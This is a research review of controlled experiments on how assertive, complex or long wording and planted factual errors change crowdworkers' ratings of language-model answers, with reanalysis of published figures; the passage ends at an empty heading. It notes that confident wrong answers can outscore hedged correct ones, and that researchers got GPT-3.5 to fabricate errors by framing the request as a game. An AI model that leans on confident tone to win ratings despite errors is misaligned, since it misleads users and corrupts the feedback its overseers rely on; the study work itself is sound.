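# How tone, complexity and length change human ratings of AI answers: the controlled experiments

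## What do these experiments change in an answer, and what do they ask raters?

Developers use human feedback, meaning people's judgements of a language model's answers, to compare models and to train them to give answers that people like. Raters, the people who judge the answers, may reward an answer for being correct, but also for its confident tone, technical vocabulary or length. Since 2023, researchers have run a small number of controlled experiments to measure how much these other qualities affect ratings. They prepare versions of an answer that differ in tone, difficulty or length, sometimes add a false statement, and record how people judge each version. Most of the answers came from models from 2023 and 2024.

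### From votes to rankings and training

A quality rating is a single score for an answer's overall quality, often from 1 to 5. In a pairwise choice, the rater picks the better of two answers to the same question, sometimes with the option of a tie. Public websites called arenas collect many of these choices. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 such votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government.

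To turn votes into a ranking, analysts commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each language model a strength *s* and makes the chance of a win depend only on the gap between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

A gap of zero between two models' strengths means even chances, and if model A's strength is 1 higher, A wins about 73% of the time. The analysts find the strengths that best fit the recorded votes, then rank the models by strength.

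Training uses the same formula, applied to single answers instead of whole models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a preference model, also called a reward model. It scores any answer, and the gap between two scores predicts which answer people would choose. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) points out that preference models also serve as cheap automatic judges in place of people. A quirk in raters' choices can therefore affect rankings, training and automatic judging. For example, if people tend to pick the more confident of two equally good answers, confident models climb the rankings, and training pushes the next model toward confidence.

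### Why ordinary votes cannot settle the question

Longer answers won more often in the French votes. Zilinskas and colleagues estimate that each standard deviation of extra length went with 8.3% higher odds of winning, after accounting for which model wrote the answer and for the answer's formatting and vocabulary. Voters may favor length itself, or they may sensibly prefer longer answers because they are more complete.

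Length here has a confounder, meaning something that changes along with the feature under study and could explain the result instead. Bold type is a clear example from the same data. Answers with more bold type had 29.1% higher odds of winning, but the figure fell to 11.0% when the analysts accounted for which model wrote each answer, so much of the apparent appeal of bold type came from differences between models.

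Analysts can try to adjust for style statistically. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes how Chatbot Arena, another voting site, adds length and formatting to its ranking formula to estimate what people would prefer if every model wrote in the same style. But adjusting for length also removes credit for any completeness that came with it. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven tests of capability. The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less well with all seven than the raw ranking did, but the margins were too small to establish a difference. *compar:IA* (2026), the platform's own account of its data, lists style among the likely biases and describes it as hard to separate from genuine preference.

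Confidence raises the same problem. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that in datasets used for training, people preferred texts that don't express uncertainty. But if a model hedges mainly on questions it answers badly, those people may have been rejecting weak answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, report a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly people rated it. They concede that the causation could run either way, since perhaps a good answer seems assertive because it is good.

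The goal is to find out how an answer's rating would change if only its tone changed. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines this effect for preference models, and the definition also applies to human raters. Let Y(1) be an answer with a given feature, Y(0) the same answer without it, and R the rating. The effect of the feature is the average of R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0)) over many questions. Ordinary data contain only one answer from each pair, and an experiment supplies the other.

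Researchers must also control who sees which version, or the stricter raters might get most of the hedged answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), each participant saw a given question once, with the answer in one style. The researchers balanced the assignment so that, for each question, each style received roughly the same number of judgements.

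### How researchers make matched answers

Matched answers are answers to the same question that differ in one feature and as little as possible in anything else. For example, the question might be whether bread goes stale more slowly in the fridge (it goes stale faster). The wordings below are invented.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Assertive | No. Starch hardens fastest just above freezing, so a loaf in the fridge goes stale sooner than one on the counter. |
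| Hedged | I'm not sure, but I don't think so. Starch may harden fastest just above freezing, so a loaf in the fridge might go stale sooner than one on the counter. |
| Complex | No. Amylopectin retrogradation proceeds most rapidly marginally above 0 °C; refrigeration consequently accelerates crumb firming relative to ambient storage. |
| Short | No, it goes stale sooner there. |
| With a planted error | Yes. Starch hardens fastest at room temperature, so a loaf on the counter goes stale sooner than one in the fridge. |

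Assertiveness is how confidently an answer states its claims, and a hedged answer signals doubt about them. Complexity is the difficulty of the words and sentences. A planted error is a false statement the experimenters added on purpose. The short version is correct but leaves out the reason, and it is hard to see how anyone could shorten an answer by much without a similar loss.

The easiest way to change an answer's style is to give the model an instruction that raters can't see. Hosking and colleagues added one before the user's request, telling the model to answer either cautiously, as if the topic were unfamiliar, or with authority. In two other versions, they asked for words suited to a child or for an expert's technical terms. But the model writes a new answer each time, so the facts can change along with the tone. For example, a model told to be cautious might leave out a fact it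 would otherwise include.

Rewriting a fixed answer keeps the versions more alike. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model add padding or jargon to an existing answer while leaving the rest alone. However, rewriters also tend to make small corrections. If the model fixes typos while it adds jargon, a comparison with the original measures the combined effect of jargon and clean spelling. Reber and colleagues propose rewriting twice, first to add the jargon and then to remove it from the result. They compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so its effect cancels out. This works on average if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to that of the jargon.

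A still tighter way to vary tone is to attach a stock phrase stating how sure the model is. Steyvers and colleagues used openings in which the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, each at three lengths. The shortest versions contained only the opening and the chosen option, so they differed by a word or so. In the longer versions, the doubt could also affect the reasoning. In one "not sure" answer to a physics question about two carts that stick together, the model suggested that the carts might move in different directions, which changed the argument as well as the tone.

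In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) asked GPT-4 for answers with minor mistakes, such as invented names and wrong numbers, or with major ones, such as bad advice. GPT-4 sometimes didn't make the mistakes they asked for, so they read every answer and edited by hand where necessary. Planting errors gives right and wrong answers to the same question, so question difficulty is the same for both. Errors that a model makes unprompted will tend to fall on hard questions, where raters probably know less too.

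Readers may not notice the intended difference, so a manipulation check tests whether they do. Hosking and colleagues asked a separate group of raters to score each answer from 1 to 5 for assertiveness and for complexity. The instructions had worked, but simply worded answers also came across as less assertive, so an experiment that varies complexity also varies tone to some extent. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how language models change the certainty of scientific claims when they rewrite them, uses a more direct question that would suit a check on tone. Participants saw two texts that made the same claim, side by side in random order, and indicated on a five-point scale which one stated it more confidently.

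A successful check shows that the tone changed, but somebody still has to read the answers to verify that the facts stayed the same. Hosking and colleagues did this themselves for 300 examples of each type of error.

### What the raters have to judge

The instructions to raters can differ even within one study. Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers (raters recruited through an online job platform) who rated quality to apply whatever criteria they thought important and to imagine how happy they would be with the answer as users. A different group made error marks, which are yes-or-no judgements of whether an answer contains a given kind of error. The researchers told this group to check for factual errors using Wikipedia or Google. Using separate groups matters because asking people about errors changes how they rate quality. People who had just looked for errors gave quality ratings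 that followed the errors more closely.

Wu and Aji asked raters to choose the better of two answers or declare a tie. Crowdworkers had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting. In a second round, raters compared answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language.

Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to estimate the probability that the model's answer was correct. They told participants not to look anything up for the trivia questions. On multiple-choice questions, participants then gave their own answer, which agreed with the model's in 82% of responses.

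A change of wording can raise one of these measures while lowering another or leaving it unchanged. Suppose every rater finds the assertive bread answer slightly better than the hedged one. It wins every pairwise choice if ties aren't allowed, but both answers may get a 4 on a five-point scale. Or suppose a longer answer explains more but also contains a wrong date. A rater who wants a useful explanation may reasonably score it higher than the short one, while a rater with a search engine will rightly mark the error.

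Higher trust can also be harmful. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers opened by expressing doubt in the first person, participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, but their own answers were more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that they followed fewer of its incorrect answers. Judged by agreement alone, the wording would have counted as a failure. A more useful measure here is discrimination, which is how well people's judgements separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Discrimination doesn't improve when a style raises people's stated probability that an answer is correct by the same amount for right and wrong answers.

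### Tone and correctness in one table

To see how style and errors trade off, researchers need to vary both. The simplest design has four versions of each answer. The table below gives an invented average quality rating for each version.

| | Correct | Wrong | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Hedged | 3.5 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Gain from assertive tone | 0.7 | 1.1 | |

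The effect of tone is the average gain in the bottom row, 0.9 points. The effect of the error is the average loss in the right-hand column, 0.7 points. The interaction is the difference between the two losses. An error lowers the rating of a hedged answer by 0.9 points and that of an assertive one by 0.5, so assertive wording reduces the loss by 0.4 points.

For anyone who relies on ratings, the most important comparison is between the assertive wrong answer (3.7) and the hedged correct one (3.5). The wrong answer scores 0.2 points higher. This difference always equals the average gain from assertive tone minus the average loss from the error, here 0.9 − 0.7, because the interaction between tone and correctness cancels out.

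Confident wording can make raters penalize errors less without making them prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one. Suppose assertive answers scored 4.2 when correct and 3.0 when wrong, while hedged answers scored 3.9 and 2.0. An error would lower the rating by 1.2 points in an assertive answer and 1.9 in a hedged one, but the hedged correct answer would still score 0.9 points higher than the assertive wrong one. Raters could also prefer the assertive wrong answer even if they penalized errors equally in both tones. If an error lowered the rating by 0.3 points in either tone and assertive wording raised it by 0.7, the assertive wrong answer would score 0.4 points higher than the hedged correct one.

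Few designs fill all four cells cleanly. Hosking and colleagues varied tone but relied on errors that occurred naturally in the answers. Steyvers and colleagues also varied tone and had many wrong answers, but these belonged to different questions from the right ones, so a comparison along the diagonal would mix the effect of tone with that of question difficulty. Wu and Aji inserted errors deliberately but varied length rather than tone. If "long" replaces "assertive" and "short" replaces "hedged", their design fills every cell, and the diagonal comparison can be read directly from their results.

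## How well do raters notice a planted factual error?

Whether a confident tone can get a wrong answer rated above a right one depends on how much the error lowers the rating. The drop is small if raters miss the error or don't care about it. In three experiments published in 2024 and 2025, researchers measured this drop by showing crowdworkers correct and false answers to the same questions and asking how accurate each answer was.

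### Minor and major errors, with and without a warning

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, took their questions from TruthfulQA, a test set built around common misconceptions. GPT-3.5 answered each question, and the researchers checked its answers by hand. They then asked it for false versions. Because its training discouraged fabrication, they presented the task as a game it could win by making things up. Minor errors had to change small details or add a twist while staying believable, while major errors had to be substantial and noticeable. When the question was what color the Sun is when seen from space, the correct answer was white, the minor error was pale violet, and the major error was neon green, with the added claim that space agencies keep this secret.

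Each of 419 US crowdworkers judged 18 answers: six correct, six with a minor error and six with a major one. Across all raters, each question appeared in all three versions. About half the raters saw a notice with each answer, modeled on ChatGPT's, that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Raters could like, dislike or share each answer before rating its accuracy from 1 to 5.

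| Answer | Warning | Rated accuracy | Judged correctly | Liked | Disliked | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | 3.97 | 72% | 71% | 10% | 14% |
| Correct | Yes | 4.00 | 72% | 71% | 10% | 16% |
| Minor error | No | 3.27 | 25% | 55% | 25% | 13% |
| Minor error | Yes | 3.13 | 32% | 49% | 30% | 12% |
| Major error | No | 2.56 | 48% | 36% | 44% | 11% |
| Major error | Yes | 2.30 | 57% | 32% | 52% | 12% |

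Without the warning, a minor error lowered an answer's accuracy rating by 0.70 points and a major one lowered it by 1.41. Raters called only 25% of the answers with minor errors inaccurate. They were unsure about another 25% and rated the remaining half accurate.

Raters could tell minor errors from correct answers to some extent, but not well. Nahar and colleagues describe this as detection at or below chance, which is too harsh. The rate should be compared with how often raters wrongly called a correct answer inaccurate, about 9% of the time, rather than with 50%, because raters could also be unsure.

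The warning lowered accuracy ratings by 0.14 points for answers with minor errors and by 0.26 for answers with major errors, but did not change ratings of correct answers. It therefore helped raters distinguish wrong answers from correct ones, since general suspicion would have lowered all three ratings. This effect was small compared with that of error severity. Even with the warning on every answer, raters judged 46% of the answers with minor errors to be accurate.

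Developers can use these clicks as feedback for training. Correct answers got more likes, which Nahar and colleagues take as a sign that training on human reactions could reduce fabrication. This seems right if the answers differ only in accuracy. But when raters saw no warning, they liked 71% of the correct answers and 55% of those with minor errors. With a gap of only 16 percentage points, style could still matter a lot. The warning led to more dislikes for false answers, but its effects on likes and shares weren't statistically significant. Raters rarely shared any answers.

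Another problem is that GPT-3.5 wrote some of the errors melodramatically. It introduced the pale violet Sun with the word "surprisingly" and the neon green one with talk of secrets and revelations. In another example, it changed Napoleon's height from about 5 feet 6 inches to 7 feet 2 inches and introduced the change with "contrary to popular belief". Some raters may have reacted to the melodrama rather than to the false fact. If so, a major error in a sober tone would lower the rating by less than 1.41 points.

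### Putting search results next to the answer

Raters in the first experiment were given no evidence to check the answers against. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) supplied evidence alongside the answers. They used 54 TruthfulQA questions and the same three kinds of answer, this time generated by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 in August 2024. Each of the 560 crowdworkers judged nine answers, three of each kind.

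One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for the question. A third group had to search Google, starting from a pre-filled query they could edit, and upload a screenshot of what they found. After rating each answer's accuracy, raters also rated their confidence in that rating, again from 1 to 5. Each gap in this table is the difference between two averages.

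| | No search | Fixed results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated accuracy, correct | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Rated accuracy, minor error | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Rated accuracy, major error | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Gap between correct and minor error | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Gap between correct and major error | 0.97 | 1.34 | 1.53 |
| Confidence, correct | 3.91 | 4.09 | 4.32 |
| Confidence, minor error | 3.53 | 3.57 | 3.73 |
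| Confidence, major error | 3.74 | 3.68 | 3.90 |

Fixed search results nearly doubled the rating gap between correct answers and answers with minor errors, and raters' own searches more than doubled it. Both lowered the ratings of false answers by about the same amount, but raters' own searches widened the gap more because only they also raised the ratings of correct answers.

It isn't clear why. People who searched for themselves didn't simply find better evidence, since about 91% of the search results in both groups contained a correct answer. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people distrust a system that supplies the evidence for its own claims.

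More strikingly, raters gave answers with minor errors about 3.4 out of 5, which is above the midpoint, even though they had access to a correct answer about nine times out of ten. Perhaps they skimmed the search results, or the results may have supported most of the answer without addressing the false part. For example, one question asked what happens if you swallow gum. The answer with a minor error correctly said that gum passes through the digestive system, then falsely added that it can often block the intestines and require medical attention. Someone who searched and confirmed the first claim could easily conclude that the whole answer was correct.

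Raters who did their own searches were also more confident in their judgments of correct answers than either of the other groups, and more confident about major errors than the group with fixed results. For minor errors, confidence rose from 3.53 without search to 3.73 with own searches, but no two groups differed by a statistically significant amount. Raters in every group were least confident about minor errors, so some of them probably sensed a problem they couldn't identify.

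Raters who scored high on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy hard thinking were more confident overall, but they were better than other raters only at spotting major errors.

At the end, raters evaluated the model that wrote the answers, giving it 3.55 without search and about 3.3 with either kind of search. A company that helps its users find errors may therefore get worse ratings.

### A null result that may not be null

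The third experiment, reported in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (Łajewska, Balog and colleagues, 2024), studied conversational search, where a system condenses search results into a short reply. The researchers chose ten questions that the top search results only partly answered. GPT-3.5 summarized passages from those results, and the researchers edited the summaries by hand into correct and false versions, each with or without a link to a source.

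One question asked where to combine mountain hiking with wineries famous for Malbec. The correct version recommended Mendoza in Argentina, while the false one recommended Penedès in Catalonia, where, as the researchers note, nobody produces Malbec. When a false version had a link, the linked source didn't support the answer.

Each crowdworker saw one version of the answer to each question and used four-point scales to rate its factual correctness, their confidence in its accuracy and their satisfaction with it. They could open the links. Łajewska and colleagues report that the planted errors had no statistically significant effect on any of the ratings and conclude that users can't recognize factual errors.

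Their results table doesn't quite fit this conclusion. It lists a p-value of 0.014 for the effect of the errors on rated correctness, well below their threshold of 0.05. The effects on confidence (p = 0.244) and satisfaction (p = 0.306) were indeed not significant. *Grounded and Transparent Response Generation for Conversational Information-Seeking Systems* (Łajewska, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, repeats both the p-value of 0.014 and the conclusion.

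Could the study have detected a modest effect? After a first run with 36 workers, the researchers calculated that its statistical power was low, so they recruited 60 more. This gave them 960 ratings, half for correct answers and half for false ones. A study will catch a difference of about 2.8 standard errors four times out of five. If the ratings are treated as independent, that difference is

2.8 × √(1/480 + 1/480) ≈ 0.18 standard deviations

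If ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, this would be roughly 0.15 points on the four-point scale. The smallest loss in the search experiment was 0.32 points on a five-point scale, or about 0.24 points on a four-point one. The full sample was therefore large enough to detect a modest average effect for these ten questions.

By the same arithmetic, the p-value of 0.014 implies a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, or half a percent of the variation in ratings. The study's cutoff for calling an effect small was 1%, which may be why the table lists no effect size. Assuming the correct versions scored higher, workers probably noticed the errors a little. Even this is somewhat uncertain, because the study added participants after looking at the first results, which makes a chance finding more likely.

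The experiment is limited more by having only ten questions than by having only 96 workers. The effect of an error on rated correctness differed significantly from question to question. If it varied by half a standard deviation between questions, a study of this size could reliably detect an average effect over all questions of this type only if that average were nearly 0.5 standard deviations or more. So the experiment can't rule out that people notice errors moderately well on other questions. The ratings also clustered at 3 and 4, the top of the scale, which left little room for differences.

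### What makes an error noticeable

Raters most often caught errors that clashed with what they already knew. Most people can doubt a neon green Sun without looking it up, but doubting Penedès takes some knowledge of wine regions. The workers who rated the search answers said they were rather unfamiliar with most of the topics. When Nahar and colleagues asked the raters in their warning experiment how they had identified false answers, 71% mentioned unverifiable claims, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. A reader can look for all three signs without knowing the true answer, but a well-made minor error shows none of them.

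Łajewska and colleagues ran a companion study that supports this explanation. They gave workers answers about debated topics that left out some viewpoints. With only 27 workers and 270 ratings, they found clear effects on how diverse and balanced the answers seemed, and on satisfaction. Readers can tell from the text alone that an answer is one-sided, but not that a place name is wrong.

Newer models may also write more convincing errors. Raters without any help took 0.70 points off for a minor error in GPT-3.5's answers in the warning experiment, but only 0.32 for one written by the newer models in the search experiment. Ratings of correct answers were almost identical in the two experiments. But the researchers also changed their instructions to the models and halved the number of answers per person, so the comparison is only suggestive. Models have improved since August 2024, and their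 errors may now be even harder to spot.

Given these losses, a confident tone would have to add more than 0.32 points to rated accuracy for a newer model's answer with a minor error to be rated above a correct answer without that tone. For a major error, the tone would have to add about 1 to 1.4 points. These figures assume that tone adds the same amount to true and false answers, which is untested because none of the three experiments varied tone.

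The evidence mostly suggests that raters missed the errors, rather than noticing them and not minding. In the warning experiment, people who rated the answers with minor errors as less accurate also liked them less, with a correlation of 0.75 between rated accuracy and likes minus dislikes. For the conversational search answers, satisfaction had a correlation of 0.63 with rated correctness. People seem to care about accuracy as they perceive it, though a good general impression of an answer could also raise both scores.

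All three experiments probably overstate how alert people are to errors when they vote on answers in an arena. The researchers asked about accuracy after every answer, and two thirds of the answers in the warning and search experiments were false. Someone comparing two chatbots for fun doesn't get the prompting that made errors count for more in Hosking and colleagues' quality ratings.

Ordinary users also don't have to check anything, whereas one group in Nahar and colleagues' search experiment had to search before going on. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) left the choice to its 199 participants, who answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. For example, it might name Asian elephants instead of bottlenose dolphins as the first non-primates shown to recognize themselves in a mirror. Participants could consult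 any website or other chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the addresses they visited.

Participants accepted wrong answers. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some participants always checked, while others never did. A warm conversational style made participants agree with the chatbot more often when it was wrong. Participants who consulted a second AI system were more accurate, but using ordinary web search didn't predict better answers. Because participants chose their own sources, these groups may have differed in other ways.

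The weak effect of web search seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, where search clearly helped. The quality of the search results may be one reason, since about 91% of those in the earlier experiment contained a correct answer. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

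## Does assertive or complex wording hide factual errors from raters?

Raters overlook many factual errors even when nobody has tried to make an answer sound more convincing. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues tested whether assertive or complex wording makes raters overlook more, using errors that language models made on their own. They concluded that crowdworkers are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers, and they found no such effect for complex wording. In their data, tone does seem to distort how raters mark errors, but by much less than the main result implies, and the data don't fully settle whether complexity has an effect.

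### The experiment

Five models from 2023 summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions from Amazon specifications, and answered how-to questions from WikiHow. The models were Falcon 40B, MPT 30B, Llama 2 13B Chat and two sizes of Command. Two of the paper's three authors worked at Cohere, which makes Command.

Each model wrote baseline answers with no style instruction, then answers under each of the four hidden instructions, which were for low assertiveness, high assertiveness, low complexity and high complexity. For high assertiveness, models had to be persuasive as well as authoritative. The models wrote 1,500 answers in total, or 300 per condition if the researchers divided them evenly.

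Separate groups of crowdworkers rated quality, marked errors and rated style. They saw pairs of answers to the same request from different models. An earlier experiment in the same paper used much the same procedure on 900 answers written without the style instructions. Four raters judged each answer in that experiment, and an error counted fully if most of them marked it and as half if they split evenly, so an error that only one rater noticed was not counted. Raters agreed least about factual errors and most about refusals.

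Raters didn't have much time to check facts. They had to look for seven kinds of error in each answer. The researchers paid £0.60 per pair of answers and report median pay of over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair.

The authors marked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. Hosking (2024), in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, explains that the authors had a vested interest in the study and so took the time to check each answer carefully. But a vested interest can also bias their judgements, since they knew their own hypothesis and couldn't be blinded to an answer's tone. They don't report how well they agreed with each other.

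### More errors but fewer marks

This table shows the percentage of answers that each group said contained a factual error, excluding refusals. The gaps are calculated from unrounded rates, so some differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rates shown.

| Instruction | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the authors | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| Low assertiveness | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
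| High assertiveness | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |
| Low complexity | 5.1% | 25.0% | 19.9 |
| High complexity | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14.3 |

Even at baseline, the authors found nearly five times as many answers with factual errors as the crowdworkers did. Between low and high assertiveness, the gap grew by 17 points. It could grow because the authors found more errors or because the crowd marked fewer, and both happened:

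(24.6 − 12.5) + (7.1 − 2.2) = 12.1 + 4.9 = 17.0

About 12 of the 17 points therefore come from the larger number of errors that the authors found in assertive answers, which isn't evidence that tone hides errors. If crowdworkers had caught exactly one wrong answer in ten, whatever its tone, and never marked a correct one as wrong, the gap would still have grown from 11.3 to 22.1 points because there were more errors to miss. Hosking and colleagues take the wider gap to mean that people are less likely to identify errors in assertive answers, but the gap alone can't establish this.

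The remaining 5 points are more interesting because the crowdworkers' marks and the authors' marks point in opposite directions. By the authors' marks, the assertive answers had about twice as many errors, so crowdworkers who caught a fixed share of them should have marked about twice as many. They marked less than a third as many. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers' marks would have concluded that the assertive instruction made the models more accurate. This matters for anyone who uses crowdworkers to compare the accuracy of two models, even if the assertive tone didn't hide the errors.

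Errors that the researchers call inconsistency give better evidence that tone plays a role. An answer is inconsistent if it misrepresents the request, for example if a summary changes what the news article reported. The researchers found such errors in 14.6% of the low-assertiveness answers and 19.3% of the high-assertiveness ones, a fairly small difference, but the share marked by crowdworkers fell from 8.5% to 2.6%. More than half of the growth in the gap between the researchers' and crowdworkers' rates came from crowdworkers marking fewer errors. The crowdworkers also had the source text in front of them, so they didn't need a search engine to catch these errors.

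### Missed errors or general suspicion?

The crowd's rate divided by the authors' rate is 57% for low assertiveness (7.1 out of 12.5) and 9% for high assertiveness (2.2 out of 24.6). This looks like a large loss of vigilance, but the ratios are detection rates only if every answer the crowd marked as wrong really was wrong.

Dividing the share of answers that crowdworkers mark as wrong by the share that are actually wrong gives only an upper limit on detection, because some marks may fall on correct answers. For example, out of 1,000 low-assertiveness answers, 125 would be wrong and crowdworkers would mark 71. If all 71 marks fell on wrong answers, crowdworkers would have caught 57% of the wrong answers. If only 31 did, they would have caught 25%, but the published rates would be the same. The detection rate for cautious answers could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 57%. For assertive answers,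 the upper limit is so low that crowdworkers must have missed nearly all the wrong answers.

Even these limits hold only if both groups marked the same answers, which they probably didn't. At baseline, crowdworkers marked 0.2% of answers as self-contradictory. The authors seem to have marked about 60 answers in each condition, and in a set that size a single tied vote would produce a rate of 0.8%. The crowdworkers' rates must therefore cover a larger set, most likely all the answers that weren't refusals.

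Some of the crowd's marks were probably false alarms. In the earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different request. Such an answer is irrelevant, but its facts are no less true, and the researchers had told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Raters still marked more factual errors in these answers. The researchers suspect that people's general impression of an answer influences their other judgements.

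With refusals left out, crowdworkers also marked 14.6% of cautious answers as irrelevant in some way and 9.0% as badly formatted, compared with 3.9% and 2.0% of assertive answers. Some of the extra factual errors they marked in cautious answers may therefore reflect a general dislike of those answers. If so, assertive wording makes people less inclined to complain about any answer, right or wrong, but no worse at telling the two apart. Testing this would require comparing the crowdworkers' and the authors' marks on each answer, which can't be done from the published averages.

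### How much could be chance

The authors' own marks come from few answers. All thirty percentages they report for these marks fit samples of 59, 48, 57, 60 and 59 answers, in the order of the table, to within a tenth of a point. These samples total 283, which would leave 17 refusals among the 300 answers they checked. These numbers are inferred from the percentages, but the match is hard to explain otherwise.

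On this reading, the apparent doubling of factual errors under the assertive instruction is a difference between 6 wrong answers out of 48 and 14 out of 57. Treating answers as independent gives these approximate 95% ranges, with the crowd's rates taken over 230 cautious and 290 assertive answers:

| Change from low to high assertiveness | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found by the authors | 12 points more | 3 fewer to 27 more |
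| Errors marked by the crowd | 5 points fewer | 1 to 9 fewer |
| Gap between the two | 17 points wider | 2 to 32 wider |

The larger part of the widening is therefore the less certain part, and it's quite possible that the assertive instruction didn't increase the error rate at all. The fall in the crowd's marks is harder to attribute to chance, since it comes from several times as many answers. If the true error rates were equal, the instruction would have changed how people judge equally accurate answers, but by about 5 points rather than 17.

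### What else the instructions changed

The low-assertiveness instruction asked models to be defensive as well as uncertain, and they refused 24% of the time, up from 3.5% at baseline. Leaving out refusals makes the remaining answers easier to interpret, but it removes about a quarter of the low-assertiveness answers and very few of the others. If the models mostly refused when they knew little about the topic, the cautious answers that were left would have been about easier topics. Including the refusals doesn't change the result much, though. The gaps that Hosking and colleagues report for all answers grow from 5.0 to 20.8 points.

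Length is a bigger worry, because the researchers noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. A rater with less than three minutes for two answers can check a larger share of the claims in a short one. Raters may have missed more errors in the assertive answers because there were more claims to check, not because of the assertive tone.

One of the paper's examples shows how much the content could change. Asked how to make sloe gin, the larger Command model followed the assertive instruction by giving a recipe with gin, sloes, sugar and water, and numbered steps. Under the cautious instruction, it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead, wrongly claiming that distillation removes the alcohol. Llama 2 only warned that sloe gin might be dangerous and recommended asking a distiller. A rater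 could prefer the recipe for its content alone, regardless of tone.

The manipulation check measures how much each instruction changed the way answers came across. This table gives its average scores and the quality ratings, all on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Instruction | Assertiveness | Complexity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 3.58 | 2.81 | 3.75 |
| Low assertiveness | 2.83 | 2.52 | 2.95 |
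| High assertiveness | 3.73 | 2.93 | 3.84 |
| Low complexity | 3.12 | 2.15 | 3.25 |
| High complexity | 3.77 | 3.30 | 3.86 |

The cautious instruction lowered perceived assertiveness by 0.75 points, but the assertive one raised it by only 0.15. The models already sounded confident without being told to. Most of the contrast between low and high assertiveness therefore comes from the cautious answers, which also differ most in length and content.

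Comparing the assertive answers with the baseline avoids much of this problem. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 2.2% of the assertive answers and 4.3% of the baseline answers, while the authors found slightly more errors in the assertive answers. This again suggests that confident wording hides errors from raters, but with samples this size, the crowdworkers' difference of about 2 points could easily be due to chance.

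The check on style also has a problem, because raters scored confidence and persuasiveness together by answering the question "How assertive and persuasive is the response?" A hesitant answer can still be persuasive if it gives excellent evidence. Hosking and colleagues also show that answers with higher scores on this question got fewer error marks, whether or not an instruction had changed their style, and they treat this as confirmation that assertiveness lowers the perceived error rate. But well-supported answers will tend to be both more persuasive and more accurate, so we would expect this pattern even if raters ignored tone.

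### Complex wording

Complex wording didn't widen the gap between how often crowdworkers and the authors found factual errors. The gap was 19.9 percentage points for simply worded answers and 14.3 for complex ones. Crowdworkers marked errors at nearly the same rate in both, while the authors found them in about 15 of 60 simple answers and 11 of 59 complex ones. Hosking says that assertiveness biases raters but complexity doesn't seem to.

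There is too little data to rule out an effect of complexity. By the same calculation as before, the gap could have narrowed by as much as 21 points or widened by as much as 10. The crowd's error marks alone are more informative: they fell by 0.7 points from simple to complex answers, and a fall of more than about 4 points would be surprising. So complex wording probably didn't suppress error marks as much as the assertive instruction appeared to, but it may have had a smaller effect.

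Complex answers, produced by an instruction to write like an expert, seemed at least as assertive (3.77) as answers produced by an instruction to be assertive (3.73), while simply worded answers seemed much less assertive (3.12). If sounding assertive were enough to hide errors, crowdworkers should have marked noticeably more errors in the simple answers than in the complex ones, but there was hardly any difference. Perhaps only explicit expressions of doubt made raters more alert to errors, or perhaps the defensiveness and poor content of the cautious answers attracted the extra marks. Either explanation would mean that sounding more authoritative than usual helps an answer only a little, while admitting doubt hurts it a lot.

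Hosking and colleagues found repetition in 1.7% of the simple answers and 15.2% of the complex ones, whereas crowdworkers marked it in only 0.3% and 3.2%. Because crowdworkers still marked repetition more often in the complex answers, Hosking and colleagues are not quite right that people wrongly perceive those answers as less repetitive. Technical vocabulary may make it harder to see that two sentences make the same point, but a crowd that caught about a fifth of repetitive answers in any style would have produced much the same numbers.

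### What the quality ratings add

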